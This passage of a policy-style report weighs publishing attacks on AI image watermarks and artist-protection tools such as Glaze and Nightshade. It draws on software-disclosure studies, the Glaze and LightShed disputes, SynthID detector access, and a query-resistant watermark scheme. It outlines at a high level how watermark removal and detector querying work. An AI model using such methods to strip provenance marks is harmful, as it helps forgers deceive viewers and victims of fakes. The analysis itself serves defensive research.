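| Kept secret, no fix possible | Day 200 | Never | All from day 200 |
| Published, no fix possible | Day 10 | Never | All from day 10, which is 190 more |

Publication lets attackers start 190 days earlier but brings the fix forward by 380 days, so it shortens the period of exposure by 190 days. Publication still shortens exposure as long as the fix arrives before day 310. If no fix is possible, publication only adds 190 days of exposure.

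A researcher usually won't know which of these situations applies. Let *p* be the probability that a fix is possible, *a* the number of days by which publication brings the attackers forward, and *f* the number of days by which it brings the fix forward. On average, publication reduces exposure if

*p* × *f* > *a*.

With *a* = 190 and *f* = 380, the researcher should publish if the probability of a fix is above 50%. If publicity brought the fix forward by only 250 days instead of 380, the probability would have to be above 76%.

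Counting days of exposure ignores how many attacks occur each day. In the example, 110 days of exposure do more total harm than 300 if publication multiplies the daily number of attacks by more than about 2.7. Ready-made code matters most here because it may add many unskilled attackers while doing little to bring forward the first skilled one.

The count also assumes that people keep trusting the mark. If a newspaper reads about the attack on day 30 and stops treating unmarked pictures as genuine, forgers then gain much less from removing marks, whether or not a fix ever comes. The newspaper needs only the finding for this, not the code. It could also overreact by dismissing the mark altogether, even though a detected mark is still good evidence that a picture is AI-generated and many people who post fakes never try to remove it.

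### What happened after people disclosed software flaws

Researchers have measured how much sooner fixes come and how much sooner attacks come when a software flaw is published. They can draw on a public catalogue that lists most known flaws, each with a number, called a CVE, and a publication date.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records of flaws from the early 2000s to estimate that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that effect stayed constant, it would bring the fix in the example forward from day 500 to about day 200. That is much later than day 120, but publication would still leave fewer exposed days, 190 rather than 300.

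The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the same team's data, comparing publicly and privately disclosed flaws without adjustment, and the plot appears to contradict the belief that publicity speeds up patches. The two results can both be right, because flaws are not assigned to public or private disclosure at random. If researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors repair those first, private disclosure will look faster even though publicity speeds up any given repair. An estimate that adjusts for severity is more trustworthy than a raw plot, but it can adjust only for recorded differences.

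The best-known study on the attackers' side is Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They compared flaws that researchers disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed first to the vendor or to security companies. They explain on the LSE Business Review site that their data came from 2.4 billion alerts by intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Siddharth Bhattacharya's seminar summary dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

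Attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms under full disclosure than under limited disclosure, and a firm not yet attacked faced a higher risk of a first attack on any given day. The effect was greater in periods when many flaws came out together, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. But the total volume of attacks was about the same. Attacks started and ended sooner, which Mitra and Ransbotham attribute to defenders adopting countermeasures faster. They explicitly decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

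These results have two limitations. Researchers who choose full disclosure may find different kinds of flaw from those who go to the vendor first. Also, a detection system raises an alert only once somebody has written a rule for that attack, so an earlier alert could mean an earlier attack or just an earlier rule.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites earlier work by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. Those secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, which is a serious drawback of silence. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. This doesn't contradict Mitra and Ransbotham, who compared two ways of disclosing a flaw rather than disclosure with secrecy.

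### What happened after people released exploit code

Exploit code, a working demonstration of how to use a flaw, is the closest thing in software to a published watermark remover. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with those patched first. The study covers nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, with repair records from about 500 organisations. When the exploit code came first, real-world attacks came 98 days earlier on average. An earlier Cyentia volume (2020), based on 473 flaws that attackers had used, found a difference of 47 days.

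Publishing code early did not seem to help defenders either. Organisations took about 63 days on average to install a patch when the code came out before the patch, compared with 53 days when it did not. Detection rules also tended to appear later, which makes it less likely that early code merely led to early detection. Cyentia's analysts concluded that "irresponsible exposure has a cost".

They also wrote that they had ruled out all other explanations, but they had not. They measured attacks from the day the patch came out. A slow patch is more likely to come out after the exploit code, and it also makes every attack look earlier relative to the patch, so some of the 98 days may reflect slow patches. Researchers could also have published code because attackers were already using the flaw. Kenna Security, which commissioned the work, sells software for managing flaws. The 63 and 53 days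 are about customers installing patches, so they can't be used to tell whether publicity makes a vendor write the patch sooner, which was Arora and colleagues' question.

In Cyentia's figures, about 20% of the flaws with public exploit code were attacked, against 2.6% of those without. Among the flaws that were attacked, those with code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity. If the code itself caused an increase anywhere near that size, it would easily reverse the result of the timeline. But attackers and exploit writers both prefer serious flaws in popular products, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the code.

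The newest evidence suggests the opposite. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave 13 large American firms early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The firms disclosed many more flaws after April 2026. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to 26 other large firms outside China without access, roughly in line with disclosures. The number that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

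Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. The data end in October 2026, so later attacks don't appear. Most importantly, Mosk studied a surge of new flaws, many found by the company that could repair them. Nobody varied whether exploit code was published for a given flaw, so the study cannot isolate the effect of publishing code.

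*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar pattern in data from the security company VulnCheck. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. However, the median time from publication to the first evidence of attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

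Exploit code is arriving faster. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub for 2.5% of catalogued flaws, and the delay after publication shrank each year. According to the review *SoK* (2026), AI systems have built working exploits from public patches within hours. If that becomes routine, withholding exploit code will help defenders very little once a patch is out, because the patch reveals the flaw.

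Defenders can also use published attack code. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a system that turns public exploits into rules for detecting attacks. For 33 of the 45 flaws in its test, an exploit was public a median of 22 days before the first published detection rule. An automatic system could have produced rules during that time, but attackers could also have used the exploits.

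All of these studies depend on knowing when attacks began, but the available dates are unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of attack and found that most of the dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw. In a first version of their own data, 40% of the supposed attack dates were the publication dates of exploit code. That error is particularly serious for this question because it would make attacks appear to begin the day the code came out. Disclosure dates are unreliable too. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws appear in a public advisory and are attacked before they get a catalogue number, so an attack "before publication" may still have followed disclosure.

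### How far the findings carry over to watermarks

The finding that applies best to watermarks is that publication makes attacks happen sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham found this in alerts from working firms, and Cyentia's comparison supports it despite its flaws. Nothing about watermarks suggests that their attackers would be slower to start using a free program, and they need less to run it.

Mitra and Ransbotham's more reassuring finding, that attacks on fully disclosed software flaws ended sooner, applies poorly to watermarks. Those attacks ended sooner because defenders deployed countermeasures that worked. Without a good countermeasure, attacks on a watermark would start sooner and then continue.

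Mosk's finding is also less reassuring than it looks. Software attackers ignored most of the new flaws because they had so many to choose from, and each flaw affected only a particular product. Someone removing watermarks needs only one attack that works, and UnMarker and DeMark both work to some degree on every scheme their developers tested. Publishing another attack of the same strength may help attackers little, but publishing the first one that is fast, general and easy to run could help them a great deal.

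Arora and colleagues' result depends on vendors having customers who want the flaw fixed. A software company loses business if its product lets attackers in. An image generator's customers mostly don't care whether its watermark survives, and some would rather it didn't. Viewers, platforms and victims of fakes want a strong watermark, but they don't pay for it. Regulators could press providers to repair their watermarks, now that the European Union requires them to mark their output, but the estimate of two and a half times comes from a market with very different incentives.

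The case for publishing a watermark attack is therefore weaker than the case for publishing a software flaw, as Shevlane and Dafoe would predict. It is weakest for easy-to-run code, which lets more people carry out the attack. Reporting only that the attack works is much easier to defend, because it can correct false confidence in the watermark even when there is no fix. Software studies that count only attacks and patches don't measure that benefit.

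Nobody has directly measured the effects of publishing an attack on watermarks, and doing so would be harder than for attacks on computers. An attack on a computer leaves traces that a sensor can record, but an image that has lost its watermark looks like any other unmarked image. A provider could keep a fingerprint of each image it generates, which is a short summary that still matches after small changes. It could then search for those images online and compare the share that had lost their watermarks before and after an attack was published. Compression and cropping would cause some losses in both periods, but they would not easily explain a sudden rise after publication.

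## Can advance disclosure help when marked images cannot be recalled?

Advance disclosure is the usual compromise in software between secrecy and immediate publication. A researcher who finds a flaw writes privately to the product's maker, gives enough detail to reproduce it, and sets a publication date, commonly ninety days away. Without a deadline, the maker could put off the repair indefinitely. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a fix and sends it to users. The researcher publishes once the fix is out, or on the deadline if it isn't.

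Advance disclosure assumes that the fix reaches whoever is at risk. In software it usually can, because an update overwrites the faulty program. A weak watermark, however, is part of the picture itself. A provider can put a stronger mark into new pictures, but the copies that people have already downloaded keep the old one.

In a hypothetical example, a provider has marked ten million pictures a day for 1,000 days when a researcher reports a removal attack. The provider switches to a stronger mark 30 days after the report, and the researcher publishes 90 days after it. On publication day, 10.3 billion pictures carry the weak mark and 600 million, or 5.5% of the total, carry the new one. A year after the switch, the new mark is on only 26% of the pictures.

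How much the old pictures matter depends on what the attacker wants. Someone faking this week's news needs a new picture, which will carry the new mark. Old pictures matter more to someone who kept a fake from last year, such as a sexual image whose victim relies on the mark to show that it is false. The problem is much worse for artists who use protective perturbations, because forgers want the pictures the artists have already published.

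### The Glaze case

Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, alters a picture slightly so that an image model detects a different style in it. It is meant to stop style mimicry, in which someone trains an existing model a little further on an artist's pictures to generate new ones in the same style.

An earlier attack on Glaze, IMPRESS, had led to an exchange of code. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the attackers' program and reported several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, including that it had little effect for artists who were not famous enough to be in the model's original training data.

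Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, then ran a larger test of Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They tried four ways round the protection, mostly combinations of standard image tools, and also trained a model on the protected pictures without trying to get round it. Each model then produced pictures for ten prompts.

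Five paid online workers compared each result with a picture from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. They chose the better-quality picture and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style. In a pilot, the answers had been barely better than guesses, so the team added a training session and accepted only workers who got at least 80% of the control questions right.

A score of 50% means workers liked the two pictures equally often, so the protection achieved nothing. A very good protection would score close to 0%. The table averages the quality and style scores.

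| Tool | No attempt to get round it | Strongest single method | Best of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 26.5% | 40.5% | 53.9% |
| Mist | 14.2% | 43.5% | 57.7% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 16.7% | 44.5% | 54.5% |

The last column is less impressive than it looks because it shows only the method that workers liked best of the four for each prompt, and with five votes per picture, a method can easily win by luck. If each vote were an independent draw at the method's average rate, and no method suited any particular picture better than another, this selection would still score about 56% on quality against Glaze, compared with the 56.6% the study reports. A real forger can also try several methods and keep the best result, but these figures don't show how much that helps.

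The middle column is more reliable. Against the strongest method, a regeneration attack, all three tools lost most of their effect, but workers still preferred the picture from unprotected art about six times out of ten. The method did about equally well on contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%), which answers the objection that Glaze's makers raised against IMPRESS.

Hönig and colleagues told the makers of all three tools about their attacks before publishing. This helped the paper as well as the tools, because Mist's makers pointed the researchers to a newer version. They tested that version and defeated it too. They also defeated Glaze 2.0, which had come out after the user study ended, but they tested it on only one artist's work.

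In a note on the Glaze website, the makers thanked Hönig and colleagues for their rigorous testing and advance warning. The makers rebuilt the attack from the paper, confirmed that it worked on version 1.1, found some effect on 2.0 and released version 2.1 with extra resistance. Hönig and colleagues then sent them the original attack code, which produced better pictures than the rebuilt version. The makers had therefore designed their fix against a weaker version of the attack. They still report that 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, though it protects smooth, flat styles such as anime less well than other styles.

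The advance disclosure went about as well as could be hoped, with a reply from the makers, a quick fix and results shared by both sides. But the fix didn't protect pictures already online. Artists can replace the files on their own websites, but they can't replace copies in web archives or on a forger's computer. A forger doesn't need many copies, since 18 pictures per artist were enough in the study. An artist with a few dozen older pictures in circulation therefore remains exposed, even if they carefully protect their new work.

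Redoing old pictures also takes a long time. Hönig and colleagues needed about four minutes per picture on a rented server. Spawning, which promotes a rival system in which artists opt out of AI training, reports 20 minutes on a fast laptop in *We tested Glaze art cloaking*. At those speeds, 200 pictures take between 13 and 67 hours, and the artist has to start again after the next successful attack. The next attack came soon, and by September 2024 *GLEAN* (2024) was reporting promising results from a removal model trained on the output of Glaze 2.1.

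### Whether imperfect protection is worth offering

Glaze's makers say the main message of Hönig and colleagues' paper is that nobody should release a protection that someone might later break, and that imperfect protection is worse than none. They answer that antivirus programs, firewalls and spam filters are useful despite being imperfect. They also argue that artists are suffering harm now, and that most artists understand the struggle is ongoing and will update their tools when they need to.

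Hönig and colleagues make the narrower claim that an insecure tool may mislead artists into thinking it is safe to publish, and so leave them worse off than if they had been cautious and had no tool. They add that the tools visibly degrade the art, and that an artist cannot check how well a particular picture is protected. Being unable to check matters because the results varied a lot between artists. Against the strongest method, Glaze held the quality score down to 12% for one contemporary artist, but the score reached 54% for another.

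The comparison with spam filters is weak. A filter that misses one message can catch the next, and the missed message usually does little damage. A picture published with a weak perturbation stays vulnerable, and a forger can wait for a better attack. Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Scientific American that programs that add such perturbations are "not future-proof tools". Ben Zhao, one of Glaze's makers, told the same magazine that digital security "is always a cat-and-mouse game". That is true, but defenders can't strengthen the protection on a picture that is already online.

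Glaze's makers have a stronger case when it comes to artists who would publish anyway. An illustrator who finds clients through an online portfolio can't keep the work private. Even a tool that stops only forgers who make little effort helps that illustrator, as long as the loss of picture quality is tolerable. The tool does harm when the promised protection leads an artist to publish work they would otherwise have held back. Neither the paper nor the makers' reply gives figures on which group is larger. A survey of Glaze users could ask whether they post more work than they otherwise would.

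The two sides also disagree about how much the attack damages the artwork. Glaze's makers say the attack discards the artist's own detail along with the perturbation, especially in faces and textured or high-contrast art. When Hönig and colleagues showed workers original artworks next to copies that had gone through the attack, the workers preferred the copies 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. This suggests little damage on average, but the test covered only two pictures by each of six artists, and the workers weren't artists. Most artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the weaknesses of tools they relied on.

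### The argument over closed code

In June 2024 the disagreement spread from papers to blogs. Carlini published an essay called "Why I Attack". Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* lists its topic as the motivations for security research. On 27 June, SPY Lab, the ETH Zurich research group behind the attack, posted "Glazing over security". The group wrote in its summary that the actions of Glaze's makers "may not be in the best interest of their users".

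One of Hönig and colleagues' complaints was that Glaze's makers refused to share a version of Glaze whose settings the team could control, although they did share the script used to train models in the original evaluation. The team had to use the public Windows program at its strongest setting and could not match the strength of its perturbation to that of Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, so their comparison of the tools is only rough.

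On the Glaze website, the makers say they keep the tool free but closed-source to make attacks harder. This is a reasonable aim, because someone who knows exactly how a perturbation works can design an attack around it, but secrecy has not stopped the known attackers. Hönig and colleagues broke Glaze using the public program, without its source code. Anyone can run that program on their own pictures and compare the results with the originals, which reveals a lot about what it does. Secrecy may have stopped other attackers who never published their failures.

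The argument for opening the code is that outsiders can then check the makers' claims. The script that Glaze's makers did share used an older image model than the one named in their paper. With a standard script and the newer model, Glaze gave much less protection than its makers had reported, even before anyone tried to get round it. The original evaluation implied a score of at most 10% on Hönig and colleagues' scale, where a higher score means weaker protection, but they measured 26.5%. The discrepancy may have been an honest mistake, but outsiders would have struggled to explain it without the script.

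Carlini has made the same point about other defences. In *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025), he said that papers often justify a defence with elaborate mathematics while the code does something almost entirely different, so reading the paper can be "almost harmful" to an attacker. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a bug in the evaluation code of a defence for image classifiers. Changing one line reduced the protected model's accuracy to zero. Carlini told the developers privately, and they responded by proposing an extra component to block the attack.

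Keeping Glaze's code closed seems to have hindered outside testers more than attackers. Glaze's makers could have let a few independent testers examine the code without releasing it to the public. Independent testing is especially important when a tool promises protection to people who can't test it themselves.

### LightShed

A year later, a second group attacked the Chicago tools and released its work differently. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) described a system that recognises pictures protected by Glaze, Nightshade and similar tools and removes the perturbation. Nightshade, the more aggressive of the Chicago tools, adds perturbations meant to corrupt a model that trains on them, for instance by making it associate a word with the wrong kind of picture. By mid-2025, people had downloaded the two tools 8.8 million times.

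LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged none of the unprotected ones. If a company collected a million Nightshade pictures for training, a detector this accurate would miss about 200. Nightshade needs only a small number of samples to work, but each sample targets a particular subject, so 200 scattered over many subjects would probably do little. LightShed produced no false alarms on a test set, but it would probably produce some across billions of pictures. These would matter little to the company, because it loses almost nothing by cleaning or discarding an ordinary picture.

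Like the attack on Glaze 2.1, LightShed learned from examples that its developers made with the public tools. Toolmakers can hardly prevent this when every artist can download their protection. Keeping the source code closed doesn't help, because attackers only need to run the program to make examples.

As quoted in Briefly's *Tech to protect images against AI scrapers can be beaten*, the LightShed team worked "under strict responsible disclosure protocols" and saw LightShed mainly as a way to raise awareness. The phrase gives no dates or details of what the toolmakers received. Hönig and colleagues' disclosure is easier to judge because it led to a public reply and a new version of Glaze. Neither the LightShed project page nor the University of Cambridge's announcement mentions a fix.

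The team restricted access to LightShed's code, whereas Hönig and colleagues had put theirs in a public repository. Anyone who wants LightShed has to send Foerster a request form, and the terms allow only research use. Later researchers have still used it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes running LightShed with its original detection thresholds on pictures protected by Glaze, by Nightshade and by both together.

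Cambridge announced the result in June 2025, about two months before the full paper became free to everyone at a conference in August. Artists therefore heard that the protection had failed before most potential attackers could read how. This order makes sense when pictures already posted can't be recalled or protected by a fix. Artists can still decide not to post new work, and they don't need the details of the attack to do so.

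Two years earlier, *Nightshade* (2023) had argued that even a perfect detector would turn the perturbation into a "do-not-train" filter, because a company that threw out every flagged picture would be doing what the artist wanted. That holds for a company that discards what it detects, but LightShed also cleans the pictures, so a company that wants them can keep them. The reason to respect the artist's wishes was the risk of a corrupted model, and inexpensive cleaning removes much of that risk.

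### What carries over to a provider's watermark

A company that runs its own image generator can replace its mark and detector without its users having to do anything, so advance notice helps it more than it helps Glaze's makers. This advantage disappears if people can download the model, because they can keep using the old version or remove the marking step.

Unlike artists, the company can also do something about old pictures, because it only has to change the program that examines them. It can keep the old detector running next to the new one and retrain the old one to recognise damaged marks. The gain may be small, however, as Song and colleagues found when they retrained a detector against DeMark.

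Running several detectors also produces more false positives. If one detector wrongly flags about 7,000 of ten million ordinary photographs, as in the 30-bit example, adding a second detector with the same false-positive rate for a new, unrelated mark brings the total to about 14,000. Each later mark adds roughly another 7,000, unless the provider tightens the thresholds and misses more attacked marks.

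Outsiders also have less to work with, because a provider normally hands out only the marked version of a picture. LightShed could generate any number of before-and-after pairs. Its approach is harder to copy without them, but UnMarker and DeMark remove many marks using only marked pictures.

Researchers who report attacks to commercial providers may not get the cooperation that Hönig's team had with Glaze's makers. Glaze's makers are academics whose purpose is to protect artists, and they answered quickly, unlike the commercial providers that UnMarker's team approached. Private notice to a company that doesn't answer only delays the warning to everyone else, so a researcher who reports a watermark attack should set the publication date at the start and keep to it.

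The warning about false security also applies to watermarks, but here it concerns viewers, such as a newsroom that treats unmarked pictures as genuine. A broken watermark keeps some value because any mark the detector still finds is good evidence, whereas an artist gets nothing comparable from a Glaze perturbation that a forger has removed.

The waiting period can also be useful without a new watermark. Most old marks are still readable before the attack becomes public, so the provider could ask large platforms to run its detector over the pictures they already host, record which ones carry the mark, and store a fingerprint of each. If somebody later strips the mark from one of those pictures and uploads it again, the platform could still recognise it. This would protect many of the pictures that nobody can recall, but only if the provider hears about the attack before the public does. It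 wouldn't help with pictures that exist only on private computers, and platforms would have to scan an enormous amount of material within a few months.

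## Should the watermark detector be restricted as well?

A watermark only helps people who can check for it, so a provider that asks platforms to scan old pictures has to let them use its detector. A newsroom also needs the detector to check a photograph before printing it, and the victim of a fake needs it to show that an AI system made the image.

Attackers also want the detector, because it shows whether a removal has worked. DeMark left the mark readable in about a third of pictures, and an attacker without a detector can't tell which ones, so posting any picture is a risk. Checking each picture once with a detector is enough to find out. Someone with ten altered copies of a fake can check them all and post one in which the detector finds no mark.

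Repeated queries can also reveal the boundary between pictures the detector classifies as marked and those it classifies as unmarked, because each answer shows which side one picture falls on. An attacker who knows the boundary can remove marks with less damage to the picture, or alter a genuine photograph so that the detector reports it as AI-generated.

Tracing the detector's decision boundary can take millions of checks, but a forger with ten copies to test needs only ten, about as many as a careful journalist. A daily limit on checks therefore hinders an attacker who wants to learn the provider's secret but hardly affects one who only wants to know whether a fake is ready to post.

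Outsiders can learn a detector's results even if the detector is private. If a social network labels every picture in which it finds the watermark, anyone can post a picture from a spare account and see whether a label appears.

### The detection dilemma

Claire Leibowicz, Sean McGregor and Aviv Ovadya described this problem in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021), before defensive watermarks were common: the more accessible a detection tool becomes, the more easily people get round it. They wrote about detection tools for synthetic media in general, most of which looked for traces that AI leaves by accident.

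"The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" considers how widely to share tools that detect synthetic media, given that wider access makes them easier to evade. It draws on views from academics, technology platforms, media organisations and civil society groups, and describes personas of people who spread misinformation, from amateurs with little technical skill to well-funded operations. It concludes that no single approach is best, and that decisions about access must take account of who will use the tool and what the adversary can do.

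The dilemma is a little easier for watermarks than for other detection methods, because a provider can replace a watermark that has been defeated, whereas nobody controls the accidental flaws that other detectors look for.

Of the personas, the well-funded operation may never need the detector, because it can run an image generator that adds no mark. An amateur who has downloaded a remover and cannot tell whether it worked gains much more from a public check, so a restriction would hinder the amateur more. Unfortunately, whoever runs the detector cannot distinguish that amateur from any other member of the public who uploads a picture.

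### Four ways to give access

| Design | Who can check content | Who can test robustness independently | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private detector | The provider | Nobody | Only what visible labels give away |
| Trusted testers | Approved journalists, researchers and companies | Approved testers, if the terms allow it | Little, unless a tester leaks answers |
| Public website with limits | Anyone who accepts the terms | Anyone, on small samples | Whether a particular removal worked |
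| Published detector | Anyone, in private | Anyone, on any scale | Unlimited answers and the detector's inner workings |

Keeping the detector private defeats attacks that rely on its output, which is why Kassis and Hengartner designed *UnMarker* to work without it. Secrecy therefore protects less than it did before attacks like *UnMarker* existed, although it still leaves attackers unsure whether the watermark is gone.

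The drawback of a private detector is that nobody outside can check the provider's claims about it. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, reports that Reuters tested Meta's checker for pictures from its own image models in July 2026 and found that it missed Meta's own fakes once they had been cropped. Cropping is one of the most common edits people make to pictures. Without outside access to the checker, the public would have had to take Meta's word that it was reliable.

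Trusted testers could find such failures too, but the provider chooses the testers and can remove them. They also can't help everyone who needs something checked. A teenager whose classmates are passing round a fake picture is unlikely to know a journalist with access to the detector.

Publishing the detector is the most useful option for independent testers, but it protects the watermark least. The provider can no longer count an attacker's checks or block the attacker, and anyone who can examine how the detector works may be able to forge the watermark as well as remove it. Withdrawing the detector later doesn't work because people keep their copies.

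The provider could also publish the method but keep the key secret. Kohli (2025) notes in *SynthID Detector* that Google has made its text-watermarking method open source. Researchers can test such a method with their own keys as often as they like, without getting detector results for the provider's real output. This is harder with image marks that rely on trained neural networks, because the networks themselves contain much of the secret. The provider could train a separate pair of networks for researchers, but an attack that beats the research pair might also beat the real one.

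### SynthID from waiting list to public website

Google has moved from restricted to public access with SynthID, its watermark for images, video, audio and text. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, announced the SynthID Detector, a website for checking files, on 20 May 2025. Google admitted early testers and opened a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. In *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025) objected to the waiting list, but thought the bigger drawback was that the tool worked mainly on content from Google's own AI services.

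The restriction soon lost much of its effect. Later in 2025, while the website was still in testing, Google announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that every user of its Gemini chatbot app could check a picture for Google's mark. It added video checks in December. The broadcasters' union EBU noted in a comparison of detection tools that the website was for early testers and journalists, but anyone could put a picture into Gemini and ask. Attackers could therefore get a yes-or-no answer about a Google picture at least nine months before the website opened.

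In May 2026 Google announced that Nvidia, OpenAI, the South Korean company Kakao and the audio company ElevenLabs would add SynthID marks to their output. InfoQ (2026) also reported an interface that let other companies' software send pictures for checking, and organisations had to register for early access to it.

Google opened the website to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It detects marks in pictures, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google says Apple will follow soon. This helped the public, because previously Gemini could recognise only Google's marks and OpenAI's checking page only OpenAI's, so a person with a suspicious picture had to try one after the other (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

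Google DeepMind explains in *Google SynthID* that it widened access after testing the website with journalists and media professionals and collecting their feedback. Kohli wrote that clear context about online content "helps you make informed decisions about what to trust". Both reasons concern users, but the conditions of use address what attackers might do with the website.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. Google deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a fingerprint of the file for 24 hours. These fingerprints could help Google notice repeated uploads of slightly different versions of one picture, though an attacker could wait a day or change accounts. Users also have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. Simons asked Google about other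 ways to sign in and learned that there are none, so people who don't want an account with any of the three can't use the detector.

These measures are unlikely to catch an attacker who makes ten checks. Google handles more than a million checks a day across Search, Gemini and Chrome, so the attacker's ten would look like everyone else's.

The website reports either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". A positive result can mean that AI made the whole file or only edited it. The help page warns that a negative result doesn't rule out AI, because the file may come from a system without SynthID or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. A free, official-looking checker may still encourage people to treat a negative result as proof that a photograph is genuine.

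Nobody seems to have measured whether removal became more common or more successful after the opening. Two months is a short time, and any effect would be hard to separate from the effect of removers already circulating in August. The change probably matters more for pictures from the other companies, since people could already use the Gemini app to check Google's pictures for the watermark.

### An argument outsiders could not settle

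Restricting a detector also limits who can check claims about it, such as Kassis's figure of around 21% for SynthID's detection rate after an UnMarker attack. Google contends that none of the claimed ways of removing SynthID works, according to *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* (2026).

Rijo cites results Google published from its own tests of SynthID-O, a version for outside partners. Under the worst of the edits tested, the detector found the mark in 99.72% of pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 83.37% for the next best scheme. If those edits were ordinary ones, such as compression and cropping, this doesn't contradict Kassis, whose figure is for an attack designed to remove marks. Google and Kassis may also have tested different versions of SynthID.

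When the claim appeared, the preprint included no SynthID test for outsiders to repeat, and Google controlled access to the detector. Anyone without access had to decide whether to believe the research group, which stood to benefit from a striking result, or Google, which had an interest in denying it.

A public website for the detector makes the dispute much easier to settle. Kassis's and Google's claims are so far apart that an independent laboratory could test them by attacking just 20 of its own marked pictures and uploading them by hand. If Kassis is right, the detector should find the mark in about four, with only about a 0.4% chance of finding it in ten or more. If Google is right, the detector should find it in nearly all 20. The laboratory would need to confirm that the attacked pictures still looked good, and the result would apply only to the current version of SynthID.

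Even smaller questions require bulk access to the detector. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester would have to check about 3,000 unmarked pictures and get no false alarms. Under daily limits and a ban on automated queries, few people would have the patience to run that many checks by hand.

A similar dispute followed a developer's claim to have reverse-engineered SynthID using only its output. In *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*, a report first published in The Verge, Google denied that the developer's tool could systematically remove the watermark, and the reporter could not vouch for the tool.

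### A mark designed for attackers who can ask

If a detector has to be public, a better solution would be a watermark that stays secure when attackers can query the detector. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, National University of Singapore, October 2026) gives a mathematical proof that its scheme does this under certain conditions. The provider adds the watermark before the image is generated.

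An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from a long list of random numbers and gradually turns it into a picture. The provider can choose numbers that look random to everyone else but contain a pattern it can recognise with a secret key. To check a picture, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting numbers, then looks for the pattern.

An earlier defence scrambled these numbers with a secret transformation, the same one for every picture. Its designers proved that it protected the mark from attackers who could collect marked pictures but not use the detector. Lee and Chang showed that the protection fails once attackers can query the detector. Their largest test allowed about 268 million queries and recovered the secret with an average score of 0.87 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and a guess would score about 0.008. It took about 23 hours on five graphics processors.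 Someone who has the secret can attack every picture that depends on it.

Nobody could make 268 million checks through a website like Google's. At a million checks a day, the whole public would need about nine months. The result shows the risk of allowing unlimited bulk access, and of a detector being leaked or copied.

Lee and Chang's own scheme keeps the permanent secret but adds a fresh scrambling for half of the numbers in each picture, so whatever an attacker learns about the scrambling of one picture is useless on the next. The detector can work out which scrambling the provider used from a hidden code in the other half.

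The guarantee compares the best possible attack with random noise. Let ε be the largest change an attacker may make to the starting numbers. Then

P(attack of size ε succeeds) ≤ P(random noise of size √2 × ε succeeds) + a negligible amount.

No efficient attack does noticeably better than random noise about 41% stronger than the attack's own change. The factor of √2 arises because an attacker may learn to tell the two halves of the space apart, but not which directions matter within a half. If the space has *d* dimensions and the attacker puts a whole change of size ε into one half, each dimension in that half gets a squared change of ε² ÷ (*d*/2), or 2ε²/*d*. Random noise of size √2 × ε spread over all *d* dimensions gives each one the same amount.

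The proof assumes that the scheme's cryptographic components are secure and that the detector tolerates sufficiently more errors in the half carrying the hidden code than in the other half. It measures changes to the starting numbers rather than to the visible picture, and it does not cover attacks that exploit the step of running the generator backwards. Lee and Chang could test for those attacks only by experiment. Their main experiments covered regeneration and an attack aimed at this type of mark, but not UnMarker or DeMark.

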